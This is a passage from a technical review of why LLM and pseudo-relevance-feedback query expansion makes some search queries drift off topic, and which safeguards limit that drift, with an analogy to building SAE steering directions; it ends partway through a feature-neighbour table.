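| Test | Improved | Unchanged | Worsened | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barron and colleagues, generated text, NFCorpus | 99 | 175 | 49 | 0.15 |
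| Same, TREC-COVID | 34 | 5 | 11 | 0.46 |
| Same, SciDocs | 262 | 611 | 127 | 0.14 |
| Barron and colleagues, related concepts, NFCorpus | 40 | 246 | 37 | 0.01 |
| Same, TREC-COVID | 16 | 12 | 22 | −0.12 |
| Same, SciDocs | 77 | 843 | 80 | 0.00 |
| Sun, HyDE passages | 7,096 | 48,339 | 4,791 | 0.04 |
| Sun, terms from step-by-step reasoning | 5,835 | 49,062 | 5,329 | 0.01 |

Even when query expansion raises the average score, it makes many queries worse. On SciDocs, where the average rose by 9.5%, about 13% of queries got worse and 61% didn't change. In Sun's test, HyDE changed the scores of 11,887 queries and lowered 40% of them. Among the queries whose scores changed with terms from step-by-step reasoning, 48% got worse. Barron and colleagues' rows for generated text make expansion look somewhat better than it is, because they show only the kind of expansion that had the best average on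 each collection.

The choice of test queries can also determine whether expansion appears to help or hurt. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*, tested Query2doc, which appends a generated passage to the query. With one dense retriever, Query2doc raised nDCG@10 from 58.4 to 64.8 on TREC's 2019 questions but lowered it from 36.3 to 33.9 on the development queries of MS MARCO, a large set of web questions. The passages searched were the same for both sets. The same pattern appeared with a second retriever. The TREC set has only 43 questions, while the MS MARCO set has 6,980, so testing on TREC alone would have given a far too optimistic picture of the method.

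Dong and colleagues then steered the retrievers, using SAEs they had trained on them. From 2,000 queries that expansion had improved, they found the features whose activity changed most consistently. They added up those features' decoder vectors, weighted by the average change, and applied the resulting direction to queries with no added text. On the TREC 2019 questions, this improved one retriever's score by 0.6 points and the other's by 1.5, much less than Query2doc's best. But no score on any of the four test sets fell by more than 0.07 points. Since the features came from expansions that had already helped, the method is more like judged feedback than like adding neighbours because they look similar.

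The quality of the expansion matters more to some retrievers than to others. On *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for searching images and text together, expansions from a 2-billion-parameter model made a strong retriever worse, while expansions from a 72-billion-parameter model improved both that retriever and a weak one. Keyword search depends less on expansion quality. *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026) reports results for BM25, a keyword search method, on BRIGHT, a benchmark in which matching a query to the right document takes reasoning. Expansions from the cheapest Gemini 2.5 model tested raised nDCG@10 from 14.5 to 28.9, and a model that cost 27 times as much per query reached only 30.0. *RAG without Forgetting* (2026) describes datasets whose queries and documents already matched well in wording and meaning, where expansion added noise.

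### Unfamiliar and ambiguous queries

Some queries are risky to expand no matter which retriever is used. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) checked a language model's answers to each query, then compared the effects of expansion on queries the model could answer and queries it couldn't.

With keyword search on MS MARCO, expanding queries with a passage written by Llama 3 8B raised nDCG@10 by 4.0 points when the model could answer the query and lowered it by 1.1 when it couldn't. With the dense retriever Contriever, expansion lowered scores in both cases, by 8.2 points when the model could answer and 14.1 when it couldn't. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, expansion improved keyword search by 9.4 points when the model could answer and 7.4 when it couldn't. On biomedical questions, the gain was slightly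 larger when the model couldn't answer, at 1.6 points compared with 1.1.

When the model lacked the answer, expansion still improved results for "how" questions but not for "what" and "who" questions. Abe and colleagues suggest that a wrong guess at a "who" question usually contains a wrong name, which retrievers weight heavily, while slightly wrong instructions still use mostly the right vocabulary. Rephrasing the query without guessing at an answer was safer. On MS MARCO, this method left keyword search results unchanged when the model lacked the answer and improved them by 1.8 points when it had the answer, less than half the gain from the written passages.

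Adding keywords from the language model improved the first ten results but pushed other relevant documents out of the first 100, and both effects were larger for ambiguous topics. Abe and colleagues split a set of TREC web topics into those with four or more subtopics and those with three or fewer. For the more ambiguous group, the keywords raised BM25's nDCG@10 by 11.3 points but lowered its Recall@100 by 17.4. For the less ambiguous group, nDCG@10 rose by 5.1 and Recall@100 fell by 4.6. Judged only by the first ten results, expansion would have looked like a clear success.

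In another dataset, where one name can refer to several things, Abe and colleagues ranked the meanings by Wikipedia page views. Expansion generally helped or did no harm when the searcher wanted the most popular meaning, and it became less effective as the meaning became less popular. If the carmaker's page gets more views than the animal's, a person who typed "jaguar speed" to learn about the animal would be among those expansion helps least.

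## Why does adding related terms pull a query off its subject?

A query drifts when the words added to it have something in common besides the subject of the search. Random errors in the added words do much less harm because they point in different directions and largely cancel out. Retrieval researchers have documented several ways that added words can share an error, and the same geometry applies to steering directions.

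### Ambiguous words

A list of words related to "apple" covers both the fruit and the company, but a searcher usually wants only one of them. In lecture slides for a course at the University of Crete, Tzitzikas gives the example of "Apple computer", which a search engine might expand to "Apple red fruit orange computer" if it picks words that occur together across the whole collection. Tzitzikas notes that ambiguous words cause fewer problems when the related words come from the results of a first search, presumably because including "computer" in that search already excludes most documents about the fruit.

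Expansion can also resolve an ambiguity correctly. In a survey of the field, Carpineto and Romano (2012) discuss the query "tiger, operating system", where Tiger is a version of Apple's Mac OS X. Adding "Mac OS X" raises the scores of pages about the software, so pages about the animal rank lower. But they also note that expansion sometimes improves precision by moving the results toward the most popular meaning in the collection, which doesn't help someone who wanted a different meaning.

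The damage seems to depend on how much the documents differ between meanings. Abe and colleagues expanded queries from AmbigDocs, which has names with several meanings, using passages written by a language model. This lowered Contriever's Recall@100 by 17.0 points when the name had two or three meanings and by 25.5 points when it had four or more. On another dataset, AmbigQA, the same method raised recall by 6.3 points for unambiguous questions and by 5.4 for ambiguous ones.

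Only 23% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA are unclear about who or what they refer to. The others are unclear about something else, such as the time. For example, "Who won the World Cup?" doesn't give a year, but pages about different years' winners use much the same words. Abe and colleagues suggest that this is why ambiguity made so little difference on AmbigQA.

### What the feedback documents have in common

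Pseudo-relevance feedback can make bad search results worse. *Improving Retrieval Results with discipline-specific Query Expansion* (Lüke, Schaer and Mayr, 2012) describes how the method adds irrelevant words to the query when the first search returns irrelevant documents. The expanded query then finds even fewer relevant documents.

Asking people to judge the documents helps, but people make mistakes too. Vakkari, Jones and colleagues (*Query exhaustivity, relevance feedback and search success*, 2004) had 26 students search for documents on four TREC topics and mark the relevant ones. Half the students used a version of the search engine that expanded their queries automatically. In their first searches, these students marked just over two documents per topic that trained assessors also judged relevant, and about two that the assessors did not.

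A query can drift even when every feedback document is relevant. The textbook page *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008) gives the example of a query about copper mines whose top results are all about mines in Chile. Even if those documents are all relevant, the expanded query can drift toward documents about Chile in general.

Rocchio's rule shows why. Suppose there are five feedback documents, each word present has a weight of 1, and β is 0.75. If all five documents mention Chile, "Chile" enters the query with weight 0.75. If they are instead about mines in five different countries, each country's name gets only 0.15. The total weight on country names is the same in both cases, but in the second it is spread over five words, so no single country can dominate the results.

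*Luhn Revisited*, a paper on choosing significant words from feedback documents, compares some relevant documents to poison pills because their off-topic material makes feedback worse. For example, half of a long article on copper mining might be about a presidential election. Judging the relevance of whole documents cannot remove this problem, since the article is relevant.

Counting words doesn't reliably remove it either. In *Selecting Good Expansion Terms for Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, Cao, Nie and colleagues (2008) found that many of the terms chosen by standard methods were unrelated to the query and harmful to the search. They also found that they could not tell the good terms from the bad ones just by how often each appeared in the feedback documents and in the whole collection. This is unsurprising given the Chile example, because "Chile" is frequent in the feedback documents and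 fairly rare elsewhere, as we would expect a good expansion term such as "smelter" to be.

### One aspect crowds out the others

Many queries combine several ideas, and a good result has to cover all of them. One topic in Vakkari and colleagues' study was the damage that ultraviolet light does to eyes. It combines two ideas, which they call facets: ultraviolet light and eye damage.

Suppose the query is "ultraviolet eye" and each word has weight 1. An article containing "ultraviolet", "eye" and "cataract" scores 2, and an article on cataract surgery that contains "eye" but not "ultraviolet" scores 1. The search engine then adds "cataract", "retina", "lens" and "cornea" at weight 0.5 each. The first article rises to 2.5, but the surgery article contains all four new words, so it rises to 3 and ranks first. Each added word is related to the topic, but all four concern the eye rather than ultraviolet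 light.

Voorhees's biotechnology query failed in this way because it gained words only for its investment side. *Better than the Real Thing?* (Kurland, Lee and Domshlak, 2005) reports that researchers saw the neglect of some aspects of a query as a major failing of search engines at the time.

Vakkari and colleagues measured the imbalance. In the group with automatic expansion, the first expansion raised the average number of words per aspect from 2.5 to 8.4, while the number of aspects covered stayed at 2.0. The students' own words fell from 4.6 per query to 2.8, and the expanded queries averaged 15 words, so the system supplied most of the words.

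The other half of the students could delete suggested words before searching again. Their queries covered 80% of the topics' aspects at first but only 69% after expansion, because both the students and the system had removed some of the original words. Across the two groups, coverage fell by a statistically significant 6 percentage points. The drop matters because coverage was the best predictor of success in the first search, although its correlation with the number of relevant documents found was a modest 0.37.

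### Words related to only part of the query

Even a perfect synonym for one query word can be a poor addition to the query. *Query Expansion with Locally-Trained Word Embeddings* (Diaz, Mitra and Craswell, 2016) uses word2vec, which gives each word a vector based on the words that appear around it. In vectors trained on general news, the nearest words to "cut" included "squeeze", "reduce", "slash" and "halve". In vectors trained only on documents related to "gasoline tax", they included "tax", "deficit", "vote" and "budget".

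The words "slash" and "halve" in the general list are close in meaning to "cut". But articles about job losses and interest rates also use them, so adding them to a query about tax would bring in a lot of other economic news.

Comparing candidates with the whole query does not always prevent this. Diaz and colleagues scored each candidate by adding up its similarity to every query word, so a candidate close to only one word can outrank one related to all of them. Suppose the query is "gasoline tax cut". If "slash" has similarity 0.7 to "cut" and 0 to the other two words, it scores 0.7. That is higher than the 0.6 "pump" would score with similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three words.

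They tested both kinds of vector on two collections of news articles and one of web pages. The table shows nDCG@10 for the best vectors of each kind.

| Collection | No expansion | General vectors | Topic-specific vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 150 queries | 0.514 | 0.545 | 0.563 |
| News, 250 queries | 0.467 | 0.472 | 0.517 |
| Web, 200 queries | 0.216 | 0.232 | 0.258 |

The best general vectors improved the first ten results on all three collections, so words related to only part of the query don't always ruin a search. The topic-specific vectors improved them more, but they are trained on documents from a first search, which can return the wrong ones. Diaz and colleagues tried to predict which queries would benefit most from topic-specific vectors by measuring how much the topic's language differed from the collection's, but the correlation was below 0.1 on every collection.

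Small changes in the added words can greatly affect the results. Lüke and colleagues built one tool that suggested related terms from a whole social science database and 16 that each used a single discipline. For the query "bilingual education", the general tool suggested "multilingualism", "child", "speech" and "intercultural education", and six of the first ten results were relevant, up from three without expansion. The best single-discipline tool kept "multilingualism" and "speech" but replaced the other two with "ethnic group" and "minority", and all ten results were relevant.

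So large a difference would have been hard to predict from the two lists, and Lüke and colleagues found the best tool only by trying all 16 and checking the results. Over 100 queries, using the best tool for each query gave a mean average precision of 0.179, compared with 0.155 for the general tool. Choosing the tool by the query's subject gave only 0.159, even though they identified the subject from documents already known to be relevant.

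The cosine between two SAE decoder vectors is a general measure of relatedness, like the cosine between word vectors trained on a general news corpus. It stays the same regardless of what the model is writing about or what the person steering it wants.

### Repeated rounds

A second round of expansion, run on the new results, can pull a query off its subject even when the first round helped. If those results include an irrelevant document, the second round takes words from it and can then find more documents like it.

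The original query's share also shrinks quickly over repeated rounds of feedback. Suppose each round makes a new query that is half the previous query and half feedback. The original query's share is a half after one round, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. The other seven-eighths then comes from documents that nobody has checked.

Kurland and colleagues tested a more extreme version, which replaces the query. The documents found in one round become the queries for the next, for up to five rounds. The method worked best with few rounds, but with more when they mixed the original query back into the scoring. We would expect this if later rounds can find useful new documents but also carry forward earlier mistakes.

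Kurland and colleagues tried to control the process by keeping only the top-ranked documents from each round as queries for the next, on the theory that these were the most likely to be useful. With this filter, average precision on a collection of newspaper articles and US government notices fell from 21.6% to 16.8%, and recall fell from 53.2% to 31.6%. A single search with the original query had an average precision of 21.7%. Kurland and colleagues don't explain the fall, but a high rank in one round means only that a document resembles the previous round's queries, so the filter can't correct an error those queries share.

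Someone could build a steering direction the same way, by adding the seed's neighbours and then looking for neighbours of the result. The first bad neighbour added would affect which ones were found next.

### The geometry of drift

In the Chile example, averaging mostly cancels the scattered errors but leaves the shared one. The same calculation can be done for any kind of vector. The illustration below uses invented numbers and is not a published result.

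Let t be the target, a vector of length 1. For a search, t is the ideal query, and for steering it is the direction that would produce only the intended behaviour. The seed also has length 1. Its cosine with t is a, and its component perpendicular to t is error.

Now add k neighbours, each of length 1. Each neighbour has three parts:

- a component b on the target t
- a component c on an off-target direction u, which all the neighbours share
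- an error of its own, at right angles to everything else

In the mining example, u is Chile. For an anger direction, it might be profanity.

The expanded vector is the seed plus λ times the mean of the neighbours. Here λ is the weight on the additions, as β is in Rocchio's rule. To find the length of the expanded vector, we need the size of each part:

- on the target: a + λb
- on the shared direction u: λc
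- the seed's own error: √(1 − a²)
- the neighbours' separate errors combined: λ√((1 − b² − c²)/k)

The number of neighbours, k, appears only in the last line. Separate errors are at right angles to one another, so averaging k of them divides their combined length by √k. The shared part points the same way in every neighbour, so averaging leaves it at full size. Dividing the part on the target by the total length gives the expanded vector's cosine with t:

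cosine = (a + λb) / √[(a + λb)² + λ²c² + (1 − a²) + λ²(1 − b² − c²)/k]

The cosine with u has the same denominator, with λc on top. The table starts from a mediocre seed with a = 0.6.

| Neighbours | λ | Cosine with target | Cosine with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 10 with separate errors (b = 0.4, c = 0) | 1 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 10 with a shared error (b = 0.2, c = 0.8) | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
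| The same 10 at half the weight | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 100 with a shared error (b = 0.2, c = 0.8) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Each neighbour in the second row has a cosine of only 0.4 to the target, compared with 0.60 for the seed, but adding ten of them to the seed raises its cosine to 0.76. Expansion helps here because the neighbours have only the target component in common, so averaging them removes most of their error.

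In the third row, the neighbours mainly have u in common, and the expanded vector points as much toward u as toward the target. Using 100 neighbours instead of 10 barely changes this, just as averaging more documents about Chilean mines does not remove Chile from the average.

With half the weight, the cosine with the target is 0.61, slightly higher than the seed's, so the expansion would pass a test that measured only the target. But the vector's cosine with u is now 0.35, up from zero for the seed. With these neighbours, the cosine with the target peaks at just 0.62, at a weight of about 0.32, and the cosine with u is still 0.24 there. Above a weight of about 0.71, the expanded vector has a lower cosine with the target than the seed alone.

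In this model, any neighbour with a positive component on the target helps if its weight λ is small enough. At low weights, the gain on the target grows in proportion to λ, while the added errors grow with λ², which is much smaller. This fits Sun's success with expansions held to 15% of the query vector.

Crowding out is a milder form of the same problem. If a target consists of two equal aspects at right angles to each other, a word that belongs entirely to one aspect has a cosine of 0.71 with the target, so it looks like an excellent neighbour. But it also has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction that means "more of this aspect and less of the other". Adding words from that aspect to the seed at λ = 1 improves the query overall, raising its cosine with the target from 0.60 to 0.77, but also makes it favour that aspect, with a cosine of 0.42 with the "more of this, less of the other" direction.

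The model is probably too favourable to expansion, because it assumes that the neighbours' errors are unrelated to the seed's. People often choose neighbours because they resemble the seed, and those neighbours may share its errors. For example, features for shouting will have a high cosine with an anger direction built from shouting matches, and adding them would strengthen an error the seed already had.

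## What has kept expanded queries on topic?

Search researchers have tried to stop drift at every stage of expansion, from choosing the feedback documents to combining the final results. Most of their safeguards raise the average score. Fewer have been shown to also reduce the number of queries that expansion makes worse, and those are mainly methods that can cancel an expansion, mix its results with the original ones, or choose all the added terms as a set.

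### Giving the original query a large fixed weight

The simplest safeguard limits how far the added words can move the query. Rocchio's rule does this with α and β, and RM3 does it with λ. Many systems that use language models have no such limit. They join the query to the generated text and search with all of it, so thousands of new words may dilute a three-word query.

Jedidi and Lin measured how much the weighting matters. For each query in 14 datasets, a language model wrote eight HyDE passages, and BM25 searched with a query built from them in one of several ways. The table shows average Recall@20, the percentage of relevant documents that appeared in the first 20 results, for three language models. Without expansion, the average was 28.8.

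| How the query and passages were combined | Query's share | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined as one text, all words kept | varies | 29.3 | 30.2 | 29.5 |
| Plain average, top 128 words kept | 11% | 32.2 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| RM3, top 128 words kept | 50% | 32.7 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| Rocchio, top 128 words kept | 57% | 34.0 | 34.7 | 34.7 |

In the plain average, the query is one of nine texts, so it gets 1/9 of the weight. Rocchio's rule with α = 1 and β = 0.75 gives it 1/1.75. Trimming the word list added 2 to 3 points, and then moving from the average to Rocchio's rule added about 2 more. The main difference between those two methods is the query's weight. That weight can't be the whole explanation, though, because RM3 gives the query nearly as much weight as Rocchio's rule does and gained less.

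Weighting also prevented losses on whole datasets. With passages from gpt-oss-20b, joining the texts lowered recall on 5 of the 14 datasets, including ArguAna, where it fell from 79.1 to 72.4. Rocchio's rule raised recall on all 14 datasets, whichever model wrote the passages.

Jedidi and Lin report only averages, but Sun's results show that many individual queries still do worse when the expansion gets a small fixed share of the weight. Weighting the original query heavily reduces the damage from a bad expansion, but it also reduces the benefit of a good one, because the weight is the same for both.

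### Choosing better feedback documents

Another approach is to remove bad documents before taking words from them. In a 1998 paper, *Improving Automatic Query Expansion*, Mitra, Singhal and Buckley re-ranked the first results and took expansion words from the new top documents. They began with handwritten filters that required a document to mention each main idea in the query. Their automatic version used correlations between query words. "Ultraviolet" and "light" often appear together, so a document containing both may cover only one idea. It gets less credit than a document containing "ultraviolet" and "eye", which is more likely to cover two. They found that re-ranking often prevented drift and improved both average precision and the first 20 results.

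A language model can do the filtering instead, and in Jedidi's comparison its grades accounted for most of the gain from feedback. Grading takes extra computation for every query, and it cannot help much when the first search finds nothing relevant. It also doesn't remove the off-topic parts of relevant documents.

Local context analysis deals with some of that material by checking the words as well as the documents. It grew out of work by Xu and Croft (1996), in *Query Expansion Using Local and Global Document Analysis*, which compared words drawn from the whole collection with words drawn from the first results. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method measures how strongly a candidate occurs with each query word in the top documents, then multiplies these measurements instead of adding them. In simplified form:

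score(c) = (δ + s₁)(δ + s₂) … (δ + sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the candidate's association with query word i, and δ is a small constant that keeps a single zero from ruling the candidate out.

Multiplying the similarities instead of adding them would fix the earlier "gasoline tax cut" example. "Slash" had similarities of 0, 0 and 0.7 to the three words, and "pump" had 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so adding them put "slash" ahead by 0.7 to 0.6. If δ = 0.1 is added to each similarity before multiplying, "slash" scores 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008 and "pump" scores 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024, which puts "pump" well ahead.

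Li and colleagues consider the method generally more resistant to drift than feedback based only on word frequency. It still depends on the first search. If that search returns articles about Chilean mines, "Chile" may well occur alongside every query word. The method could also miss useful synonyms, because an author who writes "aircraft" throughout may never write "plane".

### Testing each added term

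Cao and colleagues tested expansion terms one at a time, using 150 queries on each of three TREC collections and 80 candidate terms per query from the top results. They added each term to its query with a tiny positive weight, then with a negative weight of the same size. They counted a term as good if it improved average precision by more than 0.5% when added and hurt it when subtracted. Bad terms did the reverse, and neutral terms made little difference either way.

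Fewer than 18% of the candidates were good. Depending on the collection, 26% to 37% were bad, and the rest were neutral. The candidates for "natural language processing" included "dictionary", but also "food" and "gorilla".

They then trained a classifier to recognise good terms. Its inputs included how often a term appeared within 12 words of a query word, how often it appeared near two query words at once, and how many documents contained both the term and the entire query. About a third of the terms in the test pool were good. The classifier was right 69% to 70% of the time, only slightly better than rejecting every term, which would have been right 66% to 69% of the time. It found about a third of the good terms, and about 60% of the terms it approved were good.

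Even this mediocre classifier improved the searches. The table shows mean average precision for searches whose expansion terms came from a relevance model, the method behind RM3.

| Collection | No expansion | No filter | Hard filter | Soft filter | Only good terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | 0.241 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.296 | 0.340 |
| Wall Street Journal | 0.264 | 0.284 | 0.286 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
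| TREC disks 4 and 5 | 0.175 | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.243 |

The hard filter deleted every term the classifier rejected. The soft filter kept the rejected terms but gave the approved ones more weight, so a good term that the classifier wrongly rejected could still contribute. The soft filter worked better on all three collections. The last column gives an upper bound, found by using the relevance judgments to pick the terms, and the soft filter covered between 15% and 32% of the distance to it.

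The classifier's success depended on learning from judged searches. When Cao and colleagues gave the same inputs to a method that did not use judgments, that method raised another expansion formula's score on the Associated Press collection only from 0.285 to 0.288, while the classifier raised it to 0.309. This safeguard therefore requires a set of training queries with known relevant documents.

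Cao and colleagues don't count how many queries got worse, and the average can rise even when some do. On disks 4 and 5, the soft filter raised average precision but lowered the share of relevant documents in the first 30 results from 29.7% to 28.3%, below the 29.0% without any expansion.

A system can also learn to ignore bad additions without classifying them. Zhu, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *LoL*, give the example of an ambiguous query containing "Omicron". The top document adds "COVID-19", which helps, but the next one adds "Greek", which changes the meaning. An ideal system would never do worse with more feedback, because it could ignore anything unhelpful. Zhu and colleagues therefore expand each training query several times, using different numbers of documents, and compare the errors:

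penalty = max(0, error with more documents − error with fewer documents)

If expanding a query with one feedback document gives an error of 0.4 and expanding it with three gives 0.6, the penalty is 0.2; if the errors are reversed, it is zero. Models trained with this penalty beat the retrievers they started from and were less sensitive to the number of feedback documents than other feedback methods. They too need training queries with relevance labels. The penalty compares one expansion with another, so it doesn't directly stop both from being worse than the original query.

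### Deciding when not to expand

Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft observe in *A Language Modeling Framework for Selective Query Expansion* that expansion usually hurts about as many queries as it helps. They tried to predict which queries it would hurt and to show the original results for those.

Their best method runs both searches and compares the words in the top 100 documents from each. It picks out about ten words that are unusually common in the original results, then checks whether the expanded results still use them. Each word contributes

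log₂(its probability in the original results / its probability in the expanded results)

and the final score is a weighted average. A word that makes up 2% of the original results and 0.25% of the expanded ones contributes log₂ 8 = 3. A high score means that the expanded results have largely abandoned the original vocabulary. The system rejects an expansion if its score is higher than 95% of the scores for random one-word queries, so setting the threshold requires no relevance judgments.

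The next table covers four TREC test sets of 50 queries each. The last two columns count rejected expansions that would have changed a query's average precision by more than 0.05.

| Test set | Always expand | Expand selectively | Perfect choice | Harmful expansions rejected | Helpful expansions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 5 | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.184 | 1 | 0 |
| TREC 6 | 0.201 | 0.220 | 0.247 | 3 | 0 |
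| TREC 7 | 0.252 | 0.239 | 0.271 | 1 | 2 |
| TREC 8 | 0.272 | 0.281 | 0.301 | 3 | 0 |

This is direct evidence that fewer queries were harmed, although the numbers are small. The method avoided eight substantial losses and gave up two substantial gains. It caught only 3 of 13 harmful expansions on TREC 6 and 3 of 7 on TREC 8. On a larger set of 1,804 queries written in many styles, it rejected 11 harmful expansions and 13 helpful ones, so it did not help there.

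The three expansions it caught on TREC 8 were for "Lyme disease", "supercritical fluids" and "Greek, philosophy, stoicism". Relevant documents for these queries have to use the exact technical terms, and expansion let in documents that did not. It did not catch the expansion for "Legionnaires' disease". A legionnaire is also a soldier or veteran, so the expanded search could find documents that used the right words but were not about the illness.

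Cronen-Townsend and colleagues also tried counting how many of the original top 100 documents remained in the top 100 after expansion, but this was less reliable. Harmful expansions usually had low overlap, but so did some helpful ones. Expansion helped the query "Tourists, violence" and hurt "Lyme disease", yet the first had only slightly more overlap than the second. Low overlap can mean that the search has drifted or that it has found relevant documents the first search missed.

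Amati, Carpineto and Romano (2004), in *Query Difficulty, Robustness, and Selective Application of Query Expansion*, focused on the queries with the worst results, which expansion tends to make even worse. They calculated a number that correlates with the gain from expansion and expanded a query only when that number was favourable. This selective expansion performed about as well as the original searches on the worst queries, and better across all queries than expanding every one.

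### Combining the results of two searches

A system can run both the original and expanded queries and merge their results, as Zighelnic and Kurland (2008) did in *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion*. A document that ranks highly only for the expanded query then gets less credit than one that ranks highly for both.

Merging the two result lists helps in the "ultraviolet eye" example. The article on ultraviolet damage scored 2 in the original search and 2.5 after expansion, while the article on cataract surgery scored 1 and then 3. Dividing each score by the highest in its search gives the ultraviolet article 1.0 and 0.83, for an average of 0.92. The surgery article gets 0.5 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75, so the ultraviolet article returns to the top of the merged list.

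Zighelnic and Kurland found that merging performed significantly better on average than the original query alone and gave more consistent results than the expanded query alone.

For search engines that multiply query and document vectors, merging can amount to the same thing as reweighting the query. If q is the original query and q′ the expanded one, then

½(q · d) + ½(q′ · d) = ½(q + q′) · d

so averaging the raw scores gives the same ranking as searching once with the average query. Merging does something different when the system combines ranks, or when it keeps only the top of each list and rewards documents that appear in both.

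Kurland and colleagues describe a stricter combination for searches with repeated rounds. They keep the top documents from the final round of expanded search but rank them by the original query. Re-ordering cannot bring back a relevant document that the expanded search dropped, so it protects the top of the list better than it protects recall.

Merging usually requires two searches, and it dilutes successful expansions as well as failed ones. If the original query finds nothing useful, including its results only makes the merged list worse.

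### Choosing the added terms as a set

Cao and colleagues tested each expansion term as though it acted alone, but most terms can help or hurt depending on which other terms they are paired with. "Cataract" might improve the ultraviolet query on its own, but adding "retina", "lens" and "cornea" as well pushes the results toward eye surgery.

In *Reducing the Risk of Query Expansion via Robust Constrained Optimization*, Collins-Thompson (2009) sets the weights of all the terms together by solving a single optimisation problem. The method favours terms likely to be relevant while limiting the risk that they fail together. It can also require the expanded query to cover every aspect of the original. For the ultraviolet query, this requirement would shift weight from words about eyes to words such as "sunlight".

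The calculation resembles choosing investments. Two shares in the same industry are riskier together than two in unrelated industries, because one event can sink both. Suppose two terms each have weight 0.5, their errors have variance 1, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The variance of the combined error is

0.5² + 0.5² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × ρ = 0.5 + 0.5ρ

This is 0.5 when the errors are unrelated but 0.95 when their correlation is 0.9, in which case adding the second term barely reduces the risk. The correlated error is the shared error described in the geometry of drift.

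Collins-Thompson found that the method significantly reduced the number and size of expansion failures compared with a strong existing method, without lowering the average gain. It can also add few or no terms when every option looks risky. This makes it the most attractive of these safeguards in theory, but it requires the system to estimate well, before anyone has judged a document, which terms are likely to fail together.

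### Penalising near-duplicates

A cheaper way to get variety is to reject additions that resemble what the query already contains. Wang, MacAvaney and Macdonald (2026), in *PLAID-PRF*, did this in a search engine that keeps a separate vector for every token. Their method takes vectors from the top three passages, preferring those that are common in the passages and rare elsewhere, and adds 14 of them to the query at weight 0.7. Taking the 14 with the highest scores can produce several near-copies, so the method picks one vector at a time using

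(1 − λ) × usefulness − λ × highest similarity to any vector already in the query

Suppose λ is 0.3. A candidate with usefulness 0.9 and similarity 0.95 scores 0.63 − 0.285 = 0.345. A candidate with usefulness 0.7 and similarity 0.3 scores 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40, so it ranks higher despite being less useful on its own.

The results, in nDCG@10, were mixed. DL-HARD is a set of 50 difficult web questions.

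| How the 14 vectors were chosen | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | DL-HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion | 0.738 | 0.741 | 0.415 |
| At random | 0.741 | 0.756 | 0.414 |
| Highest usefulness | 0.759 | 0.744 | 0.427 |
| Usefulness with the similarity penalty | 0.770 | 0.744 | 0.435 |

The penalty added about 0.01 on two of the sets and nothing on TREC 2020, where random vectors did best. Wang and colleagues had chosen the settings on TREC 2019, so the result there is probably too favourable. Larger penalties hurt, because they favoured vectors that were different but irrelevant. Expansion also increased the time per query from 52 to 102 milliseconds, mostly because the engine has to search twice.

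When Wang and colleagues moved to other collections, they adjusted the weight on the added vectors for each one. Expansion did not improve the first ten results on DBpedia or NFCorpus, but it helped at every weight on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments. On all four collections they tried, expansion brought more relevant documents into the first 1,000 results.

The similarity penalty doesn't test whether an addition is on topic. For the query "tracheids are part of", the chosen tokens included "linking" and "to", and Wang and colleagues found that removing some of these generic tokens improved the results. They report averages for the penalty but don't count the queries harmed, so the penalty may raise the average without reducing that number.

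### Negative examples and human choice

Negative examples can remove an error that all the positive examples share. In the copper mining example, five articles about Chilean mines gave "Chile" a weight of 0.75. If the user marks some articles about Chilean wine as irrelevant, with γ = 0.25 in Rocchio's rule, the weight of "Chile" falls to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, while "smelter" keeps its full weight because the wine articles don't mention it. A larger γ would lower the weight of "Chile" further, but it could also lower the ranking of relevant articles about Chilean mines. The user also has to find negative examples that contain the error. Marking articles about football as irrelevant wouldn't lower the weight of "Chile" unless those articles mentioned it.

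People can also choose the added words themselves, but this did little to improve Voorhees's queries or those of the students in Vakkari and colleagues' study. A person can recognise that "gorilla" doesn't belong in a query about language processing, but judging how a dozen plausible words will work together is much harder.

Automatic expansion fails on a large share of queries, so Kumaran and Allan, in *Selective User Interaction*, propose asking users for help with only some queries. This saves effort, but the system must first predict which queries need help. The best predictor that Cronen-Townsend and colleagues tested missed most of the harmful expansions on TREC 6 and TREC 8.

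## Which features count as neighbours of a steering direction?

A search engine finds different related words depending on whether it uses a thesaurus, co-occurrence counts or feedback documents. Someone expanding a steering direction has a similar choice among at least five ways to decide whether two features are related. The table shows how each could go wrong for an anger direction.

| Two features are related if… | What could go wrong for anger |
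|---|---|
| their decoder vectors have a high cosine | A feature with an unrelated meaning gets in, or one that produces anger through a different direction stays out |
| their text descriptions are similar | A feature described as "mad" turns out to respond to the first letters of "Madrid" |
| they are active on the same text | A feature for refunds gets in because angry letters often demand them |
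| they correlate with the same labelled behaviour | A feature for capital letters gets in because most of the angry examples are shouting |
| they cause the same change in output | Two features both add swearing to a chat, but only one makes a formal letter angrier |

Cosine takes the least compute of these measures because it uses only the SAE's weights. Comparing outputs requires running the model with each candidate feature on many prompts, and a dictionary can have tens of thousands of features. Liu and colleagues chose neighbours by cosine and looked up their descriptions afterwards.

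### When cosine and meaning disagree

One of their tasks was to make a model's writing less toxic. They list the five features that scored highest for this task in Gemma 2 2B, with two neighbours for each. The descriptions, shortened here, come from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features.

| Feature | Neighbour (cosine) | Neighbour (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity in arts and design | Emoticons and emotion (0.222) | Surprise or disbelief (0.179) |
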